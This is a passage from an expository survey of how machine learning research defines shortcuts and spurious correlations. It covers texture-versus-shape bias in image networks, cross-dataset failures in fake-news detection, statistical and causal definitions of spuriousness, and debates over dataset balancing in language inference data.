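The definition also sets no threshold for doing well or for failing. The cow-and-camel rule that used the background when the shape was unclear scored 98% on the i.i.d. test and 82% with the proportions reversed. Whether that makes it a shortcut depends on how large a drop counts as failure.

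### Rules, features and opportunities

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a model's whole decision rule, but they also use the word for a single cue and for a property of a dataset. They call position a "shortcut feature", meaning a feature that helps on i.i.d. data and fails on o.o.d. tests. In the next section, they use "shortcut features" as another name for "shortcut opportunities" in the data, such as the fact that most cows stand on grass. They then list a dataset of arguments, from which other researchers had removed known cues, as one "with removed shortcuts".

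"Opportunity" is the most useful of these terms, because an opportunity exists whether or not a model uses it. Both networks trained on the same stars and moons, for example, but only one used position. "Shortcut feature" is more confusing, because only a rule, not a feature, can pass or fail a test. A model can use the background and still be right most of the time when the backgrounds change.

The looser senses spread quickly, partly through the original researchers. In *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the paper published in The Gradient, three of them define shortcuts as "solutions" but later write of objects that a network can identify by "their background, their texture or some other shortcut". *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) cites the 2020 paper, then uses "publisher-level shortcuts" to mean the house style and stock phrases of particular publishers in a news collection. Li,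 Gai and Zhang use the word even more loosely, for correlations in the data.

The strict definition has its own problem, because it depends on an intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that to the beholder. Whoever designs the changed test makes that choice. When the experimenters moved the stars around but kept their labels, they assumed that position should not matter. If they had kept the positions and swapped the shapes, the network that used position would have passed and a network that used shape would have failed. Geirhos and colleagues' advice on designing o.o.d. tests requires a "well-defined intended solution", so they recognise that the solution cannot be derived from the test itself.

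### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) studied how convolutional networks (CNNs) weigh texture against shape. The texture of an elephant's skin is real evidence of an elephant, unlike a star's position, which is irrelevant to whether it is a star.

They first took the texture away by turning photographs into silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people. But networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so this could not settle which cue they used. The researchers therefore put the two cues in conflict. With a program that repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another, they made 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They then counted how often each answer matched the shape or the texture, and ignored answers that matched neither:

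shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, had a shape bias of 22.1%. To see whether training could change this, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the preference for texture was not built into the network's design.

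The repainted pictures also serve as an o.o.d. test. The ordinary ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal ImageNet pictures, but for only 16.4% of repainted ones. Its rule is therefore a shortcut in the strict sense. The network trained only on repainted pictures reached 82.6% on normal ones, so learning to do without texture made it less accurate on those. A third network, trained on both kinds with a final round on normal pictures, scored highest on the normal ones, at 93.3%.

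The fault here is in the decision rule rather than the cue. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues described texture as an important attribute that networks wrongly equate with the definition of the object. A network that ignored texture would lose useful information, whereas a source tag can be edited out of an image without removing anything needed to detect a horse.

More recent models score higher on the conflict images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and gradually became clear, to imitate how a child's eyesight develops.

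| Tested | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, normal training | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple-choice questions | 52.9% to 73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, "visual diet" that most favoured shape | 90% | Lu and colleagues |

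The last network had a higher shape bias than any of the large vision-language models that Lu and colleagues tested. Gavrikov and colleagues also found that changing only the prompt could push a model's shape bias as low as 49% or as high as 72%. For such a model, the decision rule includes the prompt, and a single figure for shape bias can mislead.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image classifiers still rely more on texture than on shape on a new set of conflict images, and that they shift markedly towards shape when training also uses language. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), generative models, which learn what images look like instead of, or in addition to, how to label them, rely much more on shape than traditional CNNs do.

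### What the conflict images measure

Participants in the 2018 experiment were told that there was no right or wrong answer. That is reasonable for an image of a cat with elephant skin, but it means the test measures preference rather than error. Several later studies give reasons to doubt even that preference.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the shape-bias ratio does not measure how well a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which categories the model can choose from. When ImageNet-trained CNNs could choose from all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the researchers limited the same networks to the categories in the test, the figures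 for the same images were 20% and 30%. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

The repainting also covers the background, so the images show more texture than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version of the test that masks the texture outside the object. This masking raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures would have. Some of the networks' apparent texture bias therefore came from the test images.

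In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may follow one cue over another when the two conflict, yet not depend on that cue in normal pictures. They weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy a normally trained ResNet-50 kept.

- With the texture smoothed away, it kept 80%.
- With the picture cut into a 3-by-3 grid and the pieces shuffled, which breaks up the overall shape, it kept 83%.
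- With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of the object, it kept 28%. People kept 76%.

They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as that of an ear or a wheel. They are right to distinguish preference from reliance, but the three figures are hard to compare because the manipulations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A network that depended heavily on texture might therefore still do well on the smoothed images.

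The 2018 finding correctly describes what ordinary CNNs do when texture and shape disagree in these particular images, but it is much weaker evidence that they need texture to recognise a normal photograph.

### Three reasons for a lower score

A model may do worse on a second dataset because that dataset is harder, or because its labels are defined differently, as when only one team counted vans as cars. Researchers often infer instead that the model learned a shortcut from the first dataset. They can test how hard the second dataset is by training a model on it, and check its labels by having people relabel a sample using the first team's instructions. To confirm a suspected shortcut, they have to change the suspected cue and keep everything else the same.

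Haroon's study of fake news and sarcasm includes enough results to try the first check. He trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model that covers 100 languages, on one collection of texts and tested it on another. The last column gives the model's accuracy when it was trained on part of the test collection instead.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy at home | Accuracy after transfer | Accuracy of a model trained on the test collection |
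|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind (Urdu news) | Notri-Fact (Urdu news) | 92.9% | 50.1% | 95.3% |
| Notri-Fact | Ax-to-Grind | 95.3% | 77.3% | 92.9% |
| WELFake (English news) | ISOT (English news) | 98.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| ISOT | WELFake | 100% | 50.1% | 98.8% |
| Sarcasm Corpus V2 (forum posts) | TweetEval Irony (tweets) | 78.7% | 64.0% | 68.5% |

For the news collections, difficulty is not the explanation, because a model trained on the test collection does very well there. The sarcasm result is different. Accuracy fell by 14.7 points, but even a model trained on the tweets got only 68.5% of them right. About ten of the 14.7 points therefore reflect harder data. The labels may account for part of the rest, since one collection marks sarcasm and the other irony. (Haroon also attempted the transfer from tweets to forum posts, but he reports a score for it in one place and says in another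 that a technical error prevented it.)

Article length is the suspected cause of the largest failure. Fake articles in Ax-to-Grind average 117 words and real ones 35, while both kinds average between 160 and 170 words in Notri-Fact. A model that had learned to treat long articles as fake would call nearly everything in Notri-Fact fake, and this model labeled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles there (99.7%) fake.

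Haroon reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for this transfer and takes the extreme value as further support. The F1 for a class combines how many of the items a classifier puts in that class belong there with how many of the class's items it finds. Macro F1 is the average across classes. If a collection has equal numbers of real and fake items, a classifier that calls almost everything fake gets an F1 of about 0.67 for the fake class and almost 0 for the real one, so its macro F1 is about 0.34. The reported 0.005 is consistent with the F1 for the real class alone, but not with the macro average. The count of predictions is sound evidence that the model gave nearly the same answer every time, but the reported F1 doesn't strengthen that evidence.

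Length is a plausible explanation for that behaviour, but the study does not isolate it. The two collections also differ in topic, with more cricket and film in Notri-Fact. When Haroon cut all the Ax-to-Grind articles to at most 50 words and trained again, F1 on that dataset fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. A model can therefore do well on Ax-to-Grind with little help from length, but this is weak evidence about whether the original model used it. The cut also doesn't fully remove the cue, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. A better test would keep the original model, shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and check whether the model then classified them as real.

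Length is a weak explanation for the English collections. The model received only the first 256 tokens of each article, and the average article in both collections was more than twice that long, so most of the difference in length was cut off. Haroon's other suggestion, that the model learned to recognise the Reuters news agency, is more convincing, because all the real news in ISOT comes from Reuters and that cue would be of little use in other collections. But nobody tested this by removing the signs of Reuters from the articles.

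### What a pass covers

The model trained on Notri-Fact still reached 77.3% on Ax-to-Grind. Haroon takes this as a sign that articles of equal length forced the model to learn from their content. That may be true, but the score shows only that whatever the model used was also informative in Ax-to-Grind. If fake articles in both collections shared a sensational style, a model that relied on style could score well on both, but it would fail on fake news written like a news agency report.

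Geirhos and colleagues recommend out-of-distribution tests on which most current models struggle, and they expect researchers to replace the tests as models improve. This is a sensible use of limited effort, but it means that a rule can count as a solution one year and a shortcut the next, even though neither the model nor its training data has changed.

### Shortcuts that give the right answer

In two technical literatures, a model can take a "shortcut" without failing on changed data. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word neutrally. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads instructions. A light switch, for example, has two states, and each instruction is either "press" or "leave". The obvious way to find out whether the light is on after *T* instructions is to follow them one at a time, which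 takes *T* steps.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes the whole sequence at once in a limited number of layers. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each length *T*, that gives the automaton's exact states with a depth D(T) that grows more slowly than *T*:

D(T) / T → 0 as *T* grows

For the switch, a network can get the right answer for every sequence by counting the presses and checking whether the number is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that shortcuts exist for all automata with a finite number of states. In their construction, the network merges each pair of neighbouring instructions into one (two presses, for example, amount to "leave"), then merges the results in pairs, and so on, so a hundred instructions take seven rounds.

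They also trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 instructions. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. When the proportion of presses changed, accuracy on the switch task fell, and it was lower for totals that were rare in training. The network had apparently learned to tell odd from even only for totals it often saw. Counting is a shortcut in the computational sense and a correct solution, but a network that has only partly learned it also has a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense.

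The other use comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. A network first identifies concepts in the input, and the rules then derive the label from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses "reasoning shortcut" for cases where the labels are right but the network has attached the wrong meanings to the concepts.

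Suppose a system learns to add two handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. More examples would expose this mistake, but they do not always help. If a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network that confuses the two gives the right label in every possible situation.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut precisely, as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. The definition therefore includes the intended solution, which is no longer a matter of opinion once someone has specified the true concepts. The definition does not require failure on new data, and Marconato and colleagues accept that a reasoning shortcut does no harm where only the labels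 matter. The harm comes when someone reuses the concepts with other rules. If engineers put the same network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when pedestrians are in the road.

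## Formal definitions: when a correlation is called spurious

"Shortcut" got its strict definition in 2020, but Karl Pearson, who developed the standard correlation coefficient, first named "spurious correlation" in 1897 (Stigler, 2008, *Karl Pearson's Theoretical Errors and the Advances They Inspired*). He was describing a correlation that appears when people convert measurements of bones or organs into ratios, not predictions that fail on new data.

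### Ratios that share a denominator

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It is 0 if they have no linear relationship. Suppose three bones in a skeleton are each either 9 or 11 cm long, and all eight combinations of lengths are equally common. Knowing one length then gives no information about the others, so the correlation between any two is 0. Dividing the first and second lengths by the third gives two ratios with the same denominator.

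| Third bone | Possible values of each ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cm | 1.00 or 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 11 cm | 0.82 or 1.00 | 0.91 |

Both ratios tend to be large when the third bone is short and small when it is long. Over the eight combinations, the two ratios have a correlation of 0.50, although the bone lengths are uncorrelated.

In his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, Udny Yule gives an approximate formula. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the standard deviations of the three lengths, each divided by its mean, then

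correlation of the ratios ≈ v₃² / √[(v₁² + v₃²)(v₂² + v₃²)]

This equals 0.5 when all three lengths are equally variable, as they are here. An exercise in the same textbook uses Pearson's skull data, in which breadth varies by 3.89%, height by 3.50% and length by 3.24%. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length, even if each "skull" combines measurements picked at random from different skulls.

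Pearson imagined an imp who shuffled measurements in this way. Frets (1937), in *The relation of head-length and head-index of Johannsen and the spurious correlation*, shuffled the head measurements of more than 2,700 adults. He listed the breadths in reverse order, so that they no longer matched the lengths beside them. He then correlated length with the head index (breadth as a percentage of length).

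| | Real heads | Shuffled heads |
|---|---|---|
| Men | −0.43 | −0.70 |
| Women | −0.51 | −0.65 |

The negative correlation arises because length is the denominator of the index. Frets had earlier explained it as compensating growth, in which a longer head grows narrower, but the correlation was even stronger in the shuffled heads, where growth could not have caused it.

Yule cautioned that correlations between ratios need not mislead. His textbook also covers the opposite case, in which the ratios are uncorrelated and the absolute measurements show the spurious correlation. Which correlation misleads depends on whether the underlying causes determine the ratios or the absolute measurements, which arithmetic alone can't determine.

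Pearson also called a correlation spurious when it came from mixing groups. In a passage quoted on *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he wrote that a mixture of different groups will show some correlation even if none of the groups does, and that this "may properly be called spurious". Merging two sources of pictures can have the same effect. Suppose 80% of the pictures on one website show horses and 80% carry a source tag, while on another website both figures are 20%, and the tag is unrelated to horses within each website. In an equal mixture of the two, 68% of the tagged pictures show horses, compared with 50% of all pictures.

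### Correlation without causation

*Spurious Correlation* (Simon, 1954) uses causation to distinguish genuine correlations from spurious ones. To tell which kind a correlation is, a researcher has to add further variables to the original two and make assumptions about how they all affect one another. The correlation is genuine if the original two are causally related in this wider system.

A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense and still be useful. A barometer's needle falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain, so the correlation between needle and storm is spurious in this sense. But the correlation is real and stable, and a forecaster who ignored it would make worse forecasts. Statisticians use "spurious" to warn against drawing a causal conclusion, whereas machine learning researchers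 usually use it to warn against using the cue at all.

The usual machine learning example of a spurious correlation, between grass and cows, is harder to classify because the answer depends on which wider system the researcher has in mind. Cows eat grass and farmers keep them on it, so the correlation is genuine in a causal account of farms. But in a causal account of how the pictures get their labels, the grass does not cause the label, since an annotator looks at the animal and would still write "cow" if someone replaced the grass with sand.

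### No single word may inform the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a much stricter definition for language data. They observed that papers on dataset artifacts usually don't specify how to tell a spurious correlation from a legitimate one. Under their definition, all "simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious" in a language understanding task. A simple feature is typically the presence of one word.

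They define a competency problem as a task in which no such feature changes the probability of any label. With two labels, this means

p(y = 1 given x) = 0.5

for every word x. In such a task, all the information about the label lies in how words combine.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It appears more often in positive reviews, but it can also follow a negation or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but call it a red herring for someone who wants to build a machine that understands how people express sentiment. Their definition therefore assumes the second goal.

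The definition from Gardner and colleagues also reverses the standard that Torralba and Efros had in mind, by which a random sample of real film reviews would be unbiased. Gardner and colleagues use as their standard an ideal distribution in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so a random sample of what people write deviates from it.

### Bias as rejected examples

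Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how such deviations arise. A writer draws examples from the ideal distribution. When a negative review contains "amazing", the writer rejects it with probability *r* and draws again.

Let *f* be the share of reviews in the ideal distribution that contain "amazing". Half of these are positive and half are negative.

- The positive ones make up *f*/2 of all draws, and the writer keeps them all.
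- The negative ones also make up *f*/2, and the writer keeps a share 1 − *r* of them.

Replacement reviews come from the same distribution and go through the same filter, so they don't alter the proportions. Among the reviews with "amazing" that the writer keeps,

p(positive given "amazing") = (*f*/2) / [*f*/2 + (1 − *r*) × *f*/2] = 1 / (2 − *r*)

The result doesn't depend on how common the word is. It is 0.5 if the writer rejects nothing, about 0.67 if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if the writer rejects every negative review with the word. A rejection rate of only 18% gives 0.55.

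Gardner and colleagues think the outcome resembles that of many human biases, including habits that come from a task's instructions, though they don't suggest that people really write this way. The formula also shows why collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. As the dataset grows, the observed proportion approaches 1/(2 − *r*), not 0.5.

### Artifacts that depend on the size of a dataset

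In this framework, a word is an artifact if its observed proportion differs from the ideal by more than chance would explain. If p̂ is the observed proportion, p₀ is the ideal one and *n* is the number of times the word occurs, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which shrinks as *n* grows. Suppose 55% of a word's occurrences are in positive reviews.

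| Occurrences of the word | Typical chance deviation | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 2,500 | 0.01 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 10 |

For SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on photo captions, Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and used a strict threshold, a z of about 5, to allow for so many tests. By that threshold, a word with a proportion of 0.55 is not an artifact at 100 occurrences but clearly is one at 10,000, even if the writers' rejection rate was the same.

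Whether something is an artifact in this sense therefore depends partly on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer artifacts in a random 24% of the SNLI training data than in the whole. The writers' habits were the same in the smaller sample, but there was less evidence of them. In a much larger dataset, a word with a million occurrences would reach a z of 5 with a proportion of only 0.5025, which would be almost useless for guessing labels. The test is good for finding out whether a bias is detectable, but z is a poor measure of the bias's strength.

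The test finds words that the earlier lists missed. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by how strongly they point to a label, which favours words such as "nobody". The z-statistic also rises with a word's frequency. The words "for" and "to" have the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues don't follow the test in every case, however. They also applied it to the problem of deciding whether a phrase belongs with the verb ("We ate spaghetti with forks") or with the noun ("We ate spaghetti with meatballs"), using pairs of a verb and a preposition as features. Some of these pairs almost always go with one answer, and they exempt them. After "have", for example, a phrase beginning with "of" can belong to the verb only in archaic or odd constructions. This exemption is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English as well as on the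 statistic.

### Single words as input to trained models

Gardner and colleagues tested whether two language models pick up these correlations. They used ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They gave each model one word at a time, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the two probabilities it assigned to each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest.

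| Dataset | Label | Extra probability for high-z words |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 points |
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 points |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 points |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 points |

These are measurements of trained models, unlike the z-statistic. They show that the model trained on SNLI leans towards the expected label when it sees only the word. They are weaker evidence about normal sentences, because a one-word input is very unusual and other words might outweigh the effect. Gardner and colleagues used one-word inputs because automatically swapping words in real sentences would mostly produce nonsense. The two groups of words probably also differ in frequency, since a word usually needs many occurrences to reach a high z.

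### Pizza, "delicious" and "wasn't"

Suppose reviewers like pizza, and a collection of reviews contains the sentence "the pizza was amazing". "Pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive sentiment. Gardner and colleagues' definition treats every word alike, so it has the odd result that both correlations are spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) points out two differences between the words. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Also, replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

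Eisenstein separates two properties. A word is uninformative if knowing that it is present doesn't change the probability of any label. A label is counterfactually invariant to a word if changing the word, and nothing else, would never change the label. Researchers can check the first property by counting, but to check the second they need a causal model of what determines the label.

He shows that neither property implies the other by means of a toy grammar. Every sentence consists of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". The verb and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it. A number α controls how the grammar combines foods with sentiments:

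| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

If the grammar always expresses the intended food and sentiment, a pizza sentence is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α = 0.6. The word "pizza" is then informative about sentiment, although swapping it for "sushi" would never change a sentence's sentiment. The correlation is spurious in the causal sense, and it will mislead a model wherever reviewers prefer sushi.

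For the opposite case, suppose half of the positive sentences use a plain verb and a positive adjective, and the other half use a negated verb and a negative adjective. Half of the negative sentences use a plain verb and a negative adjective, and the rest use a negated verb and a positive adjective.

| | "delicious" | "disappointing" |
|---|---|---|
| **"was"** | Positive | Negative |
| **"wasn't"** | Negative | Positive |

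All four combinations are now equally common, so neither the verb nor the adjective alone gives any information about the sentiment, yet changing either word always reverses it. Feng and colleagues arranged their code words in the same way to defeat partial-input baselines.

That balance is fragile. If 90% of the sentences of both kinds contain no negation, which is closer to how people write, "was" remains uninformative but 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. Gardner and colleagues would attribute this deviation to biased sampling. Eisenstein replies that it doesn't meet any reasonable definition of bias, since people are just using negation in fewer than half of their sentences. In a larger grammar, more conditions must hold for every word to be uninformative, and he expects datasets that meet them all to be vanishingly rare.

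He recommends concentrating on words that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, like "pizza". This is better than treating all correlations alike, because correlations with these words are the most likely to reverse in other data. It requires knowledge of the task, and no complete causal model of language is available, but a partial one may be enough. For example, it could include the rule that changing the actors' names should not change the sentiment of a film review.

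Eisenstein's causal model also depends on a choice of direction. He treats the text as the cause of the label, which fits an annotator who reads a review and then labels it. He accepts that the sentiment could instead be the cause, since a reviewer usually has an opinion before writing. Neither of his properties explains why people worry more about negation words than about adjectives. In the toy grammar, "wasn't" and "disappointing" play parallel roles, although the discovery about negation in SNLI helped start the debate.

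### Irrelevant names and necessary negations

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares the name "Spielberg" in a film review with the word "not" in a hypothesis. A model should ignore the name, because the review would be just as positive without it. But given the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", a model can't determine the right label without taking "not" into account.

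To express the difference they use two probabilities from the theory of causation, both for a particular word and a particular label.

- The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that have the word and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context took its place.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that have neither. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

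"Spielberg" has low PN and low PS for a positive review. "Not" often has high PN for contradiction, but low PS, because adding it to other pairs often doesn't produce a contradiction. Both values depend on the context. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", the pair would remain a contradiction without "not". Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts, and define

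spuriousness of a word for a label = 1 − PS

This makes spuriousness a matter of degree. They admit that a strict reading would count almost every word as spurious, since context can nearly always change a word's effect. They suggest treating words with a high PS as non-spurious in practice.

A word can have a spuriousness of 0 even when a model can't safely infer the label from it. In Eisenstein's toy grammar, the only positive sentences without "wasn't" are those with "was delicious", and changing "was" to "wasn't" makes all of them negative. "Wasn't" therefore has a PS of 1 for negative sentiment and a spuriousness of 0. Yet in the balanced version, half of the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, so a model that treated the word as a sign of negative sentiment would be wrong on half of the sentences that contain it. The score is 0 because PS measures what happens when someone inserts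 the word into an example with a different label.

The distinction between irrelevant and necessary words is still useful because it changes how researchers should test a model. They can replace an irrelevant word and check that the answer stays the same. Replacing a necessary word such as "not" should change the answer, so they have to keep it and change the rest of the sentence, which creates other difficulties.

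Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap. In MultiNLI, hypotheses that share many words with the premise tend to follow from it. The researchers trained two models on MultiNLI and tested them on two sets of pairs with high overlap. One was HANS, a challenge set built for this purpose, and the other came from MultiNLI's development set, which is separate from its training set.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, not entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, not entailment |
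|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa seems to infer entailment from overlap in nearly half of the HANS cases where it shouldn't, but it rarely does so on MultiNLI. The HANS pairs also require understanding constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice in "The senators were helped by the managers". Unfamiliar grammar, rather than reliance on overlap, may therefore explain part of the low score on HANS.

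The two kinds of word also need different remedies. If reviews that mention "Titanic" are mostly positive, balancing the labels of those reviews can make a model's accuracy independent of the word. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing didn't make accuracy independent of necessary features, and that removing those features from a model's internal representation substantially reduced its performance.

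### How much to balance

Gardner and colleagues' definition suggests a remedy, which is to change a dataset until no single word is informative. One method is to ask people to make small edits to existing examples and label the results. Suppose a word occurs with the positive label in a share *p* of examples, and the edits leave the word in place but reverse the label with probability *s*. If that probability doesn't depend on the original label, the new share is

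*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*

With *p* = 0.7, edits that always reverse the label give 0.3, which reverses the correlation, while edits that reverse the label half the time give 0.5, which removes it. Gardner and colleagues prove a more general version under assumptions they concede are unrealistic for human editors. The data they examined fit the prediction. In edited questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label in 43% of cases for the median word, and almost no words remained significantly correlated with the label. In edited film reviews, the label always changed, and the edited set had as many such correlations as the original.

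Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that balancing can succeed. They imagine a training set with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels. But a model can memorise the four pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If a word is spurious because context can change its effect, the same argument applies to pairs of words and to longer phrases.

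If every word and every combination of words is balanced across the labels, a model has nothing left to learn. In the table of verbs and adjectives, balancing the pairs would mean labelling half of the "was delicious" sentences negative. Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of single words as simple features is somewhat arbitrary. They can choose to balance only single words, but then they can't claim that a balanced dataset forces a model to understand how words combine.

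Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that full balancing is undesirable because it discards meaningful information. People rely on defaults when the context is incomplete. In 2022, a reader asked to name the US president would normally answer "Joe Biden", although the right answer would be different in a discussion of 2019 or of the television series *The West Wing*. Readers also assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, because people usually are. A dataset that balanced out such regularities would prevent a model from learning these defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models richer contexts and teach them to abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient.

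This objection is strong against balanced training data but weaker against balanced tests. A test in which "delicious" is uninformative can still check whether a model handles negation, even if the model learned elsewhere that the word is usually praise. Gardner and colleagues want competency data for testing, and say only that they "presumably" want it for training too.

### Correlations that don't hold elsewhere

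Schwartz and Stanovsky found three meanings of "spurious correlation" in research on language data. They call Gardner and colleagues' definition "every-word". An "ingenuine" correlation has no apparent reason behind it, like the one between the word "cat" and the contradiction label in SNLI. Whether a correlation is ingenuine is partly subjective, because some people would see a good reason for the link between "not" and contradiction. An "ungeneralizable" correlation works for some examples but fails in new contexts.

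Most machine learning papers seem to have this last sense in mind. Arjovsky and colleagues gave it an influential form in 2019, with their concern for correlations that vary between environments, such as different places or different ways of collecting data. In symbols, a cue is unstable if

P(label given cue, in environment 1) ≠ P(label given cue, in environment 2)

for some pair of environments that matter. If 90% of the animals on grass are cows in one country and 10% are in another, grass is an unstable cue. A single shuffled dataset can't reveal this.

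Eisenstein connects instability to causation. When the setting changes, usually only a few parts of a causal system change, and in language, word and topic frequencies are more likely to shift than meanings. A correlation that depends on reviewers' taste in food is therefore less stable than one that depends on what "delicious" means. This is a good rule of thumb, but the barometer is an exception. Its readings don't cause storms, but they correlate with storms almost everywhere.

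### What each definition applies to

| Definition | What it applies to | What a researcher needs besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's ratios | Two calculated quantities | Knowledge of how someone calculated them |
| Simon's causal sense | A pair of variables in a causal system | Assumptions about the system |
| Competency problem | A whole distribution | A choice of simple features |
| Artifact, for Gardner and colleagues | A cue and a label in one dataset | An ideal proportion and a significance threshold |
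| Invariance, for Eisenstein | A cue and a label in a causal model | The causal model |
| Spuriousness, for Joshi and colleagues | One value of a cue and one label | Labels for altered examples, or knowledge of the task |
| Instability | A cue and a label across several distributions | A choice of environments |

These definitions all apply to a cue and a label together, not to a cue alone or to a trained model. "Spurious feature" is a convenient abbreviation, but it leaves out the label, and the word "not", for example, may be spurious for one label and less so for another.

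## Controlled experiments: a cue in the data and a cue in the model

None of these definitions determines what a model trained on the data will do, but researchers often infer it from the data. Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, trained one small network on both sentences of the SNLI pairs, which scored 89.4%, and another on the hypotheses alone, which scored 61.6%. Jaimes concluded that any accuracy between chance (33.3%) and 61.6% "likely relies on spurious correlations". But 61.6% is the second network's score, and the first network might get the same pairs right by comparing the two sentences.

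Researchers can run a controlled experiment by changing only the input to a trained model, only the training data, or only one part of the model.

### New premises for old hypotheses

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the problem to teaching a person. Someone who sees only the hypotheses has to rely on artifacts, but someone who sees both sentences may still learn the task properly.

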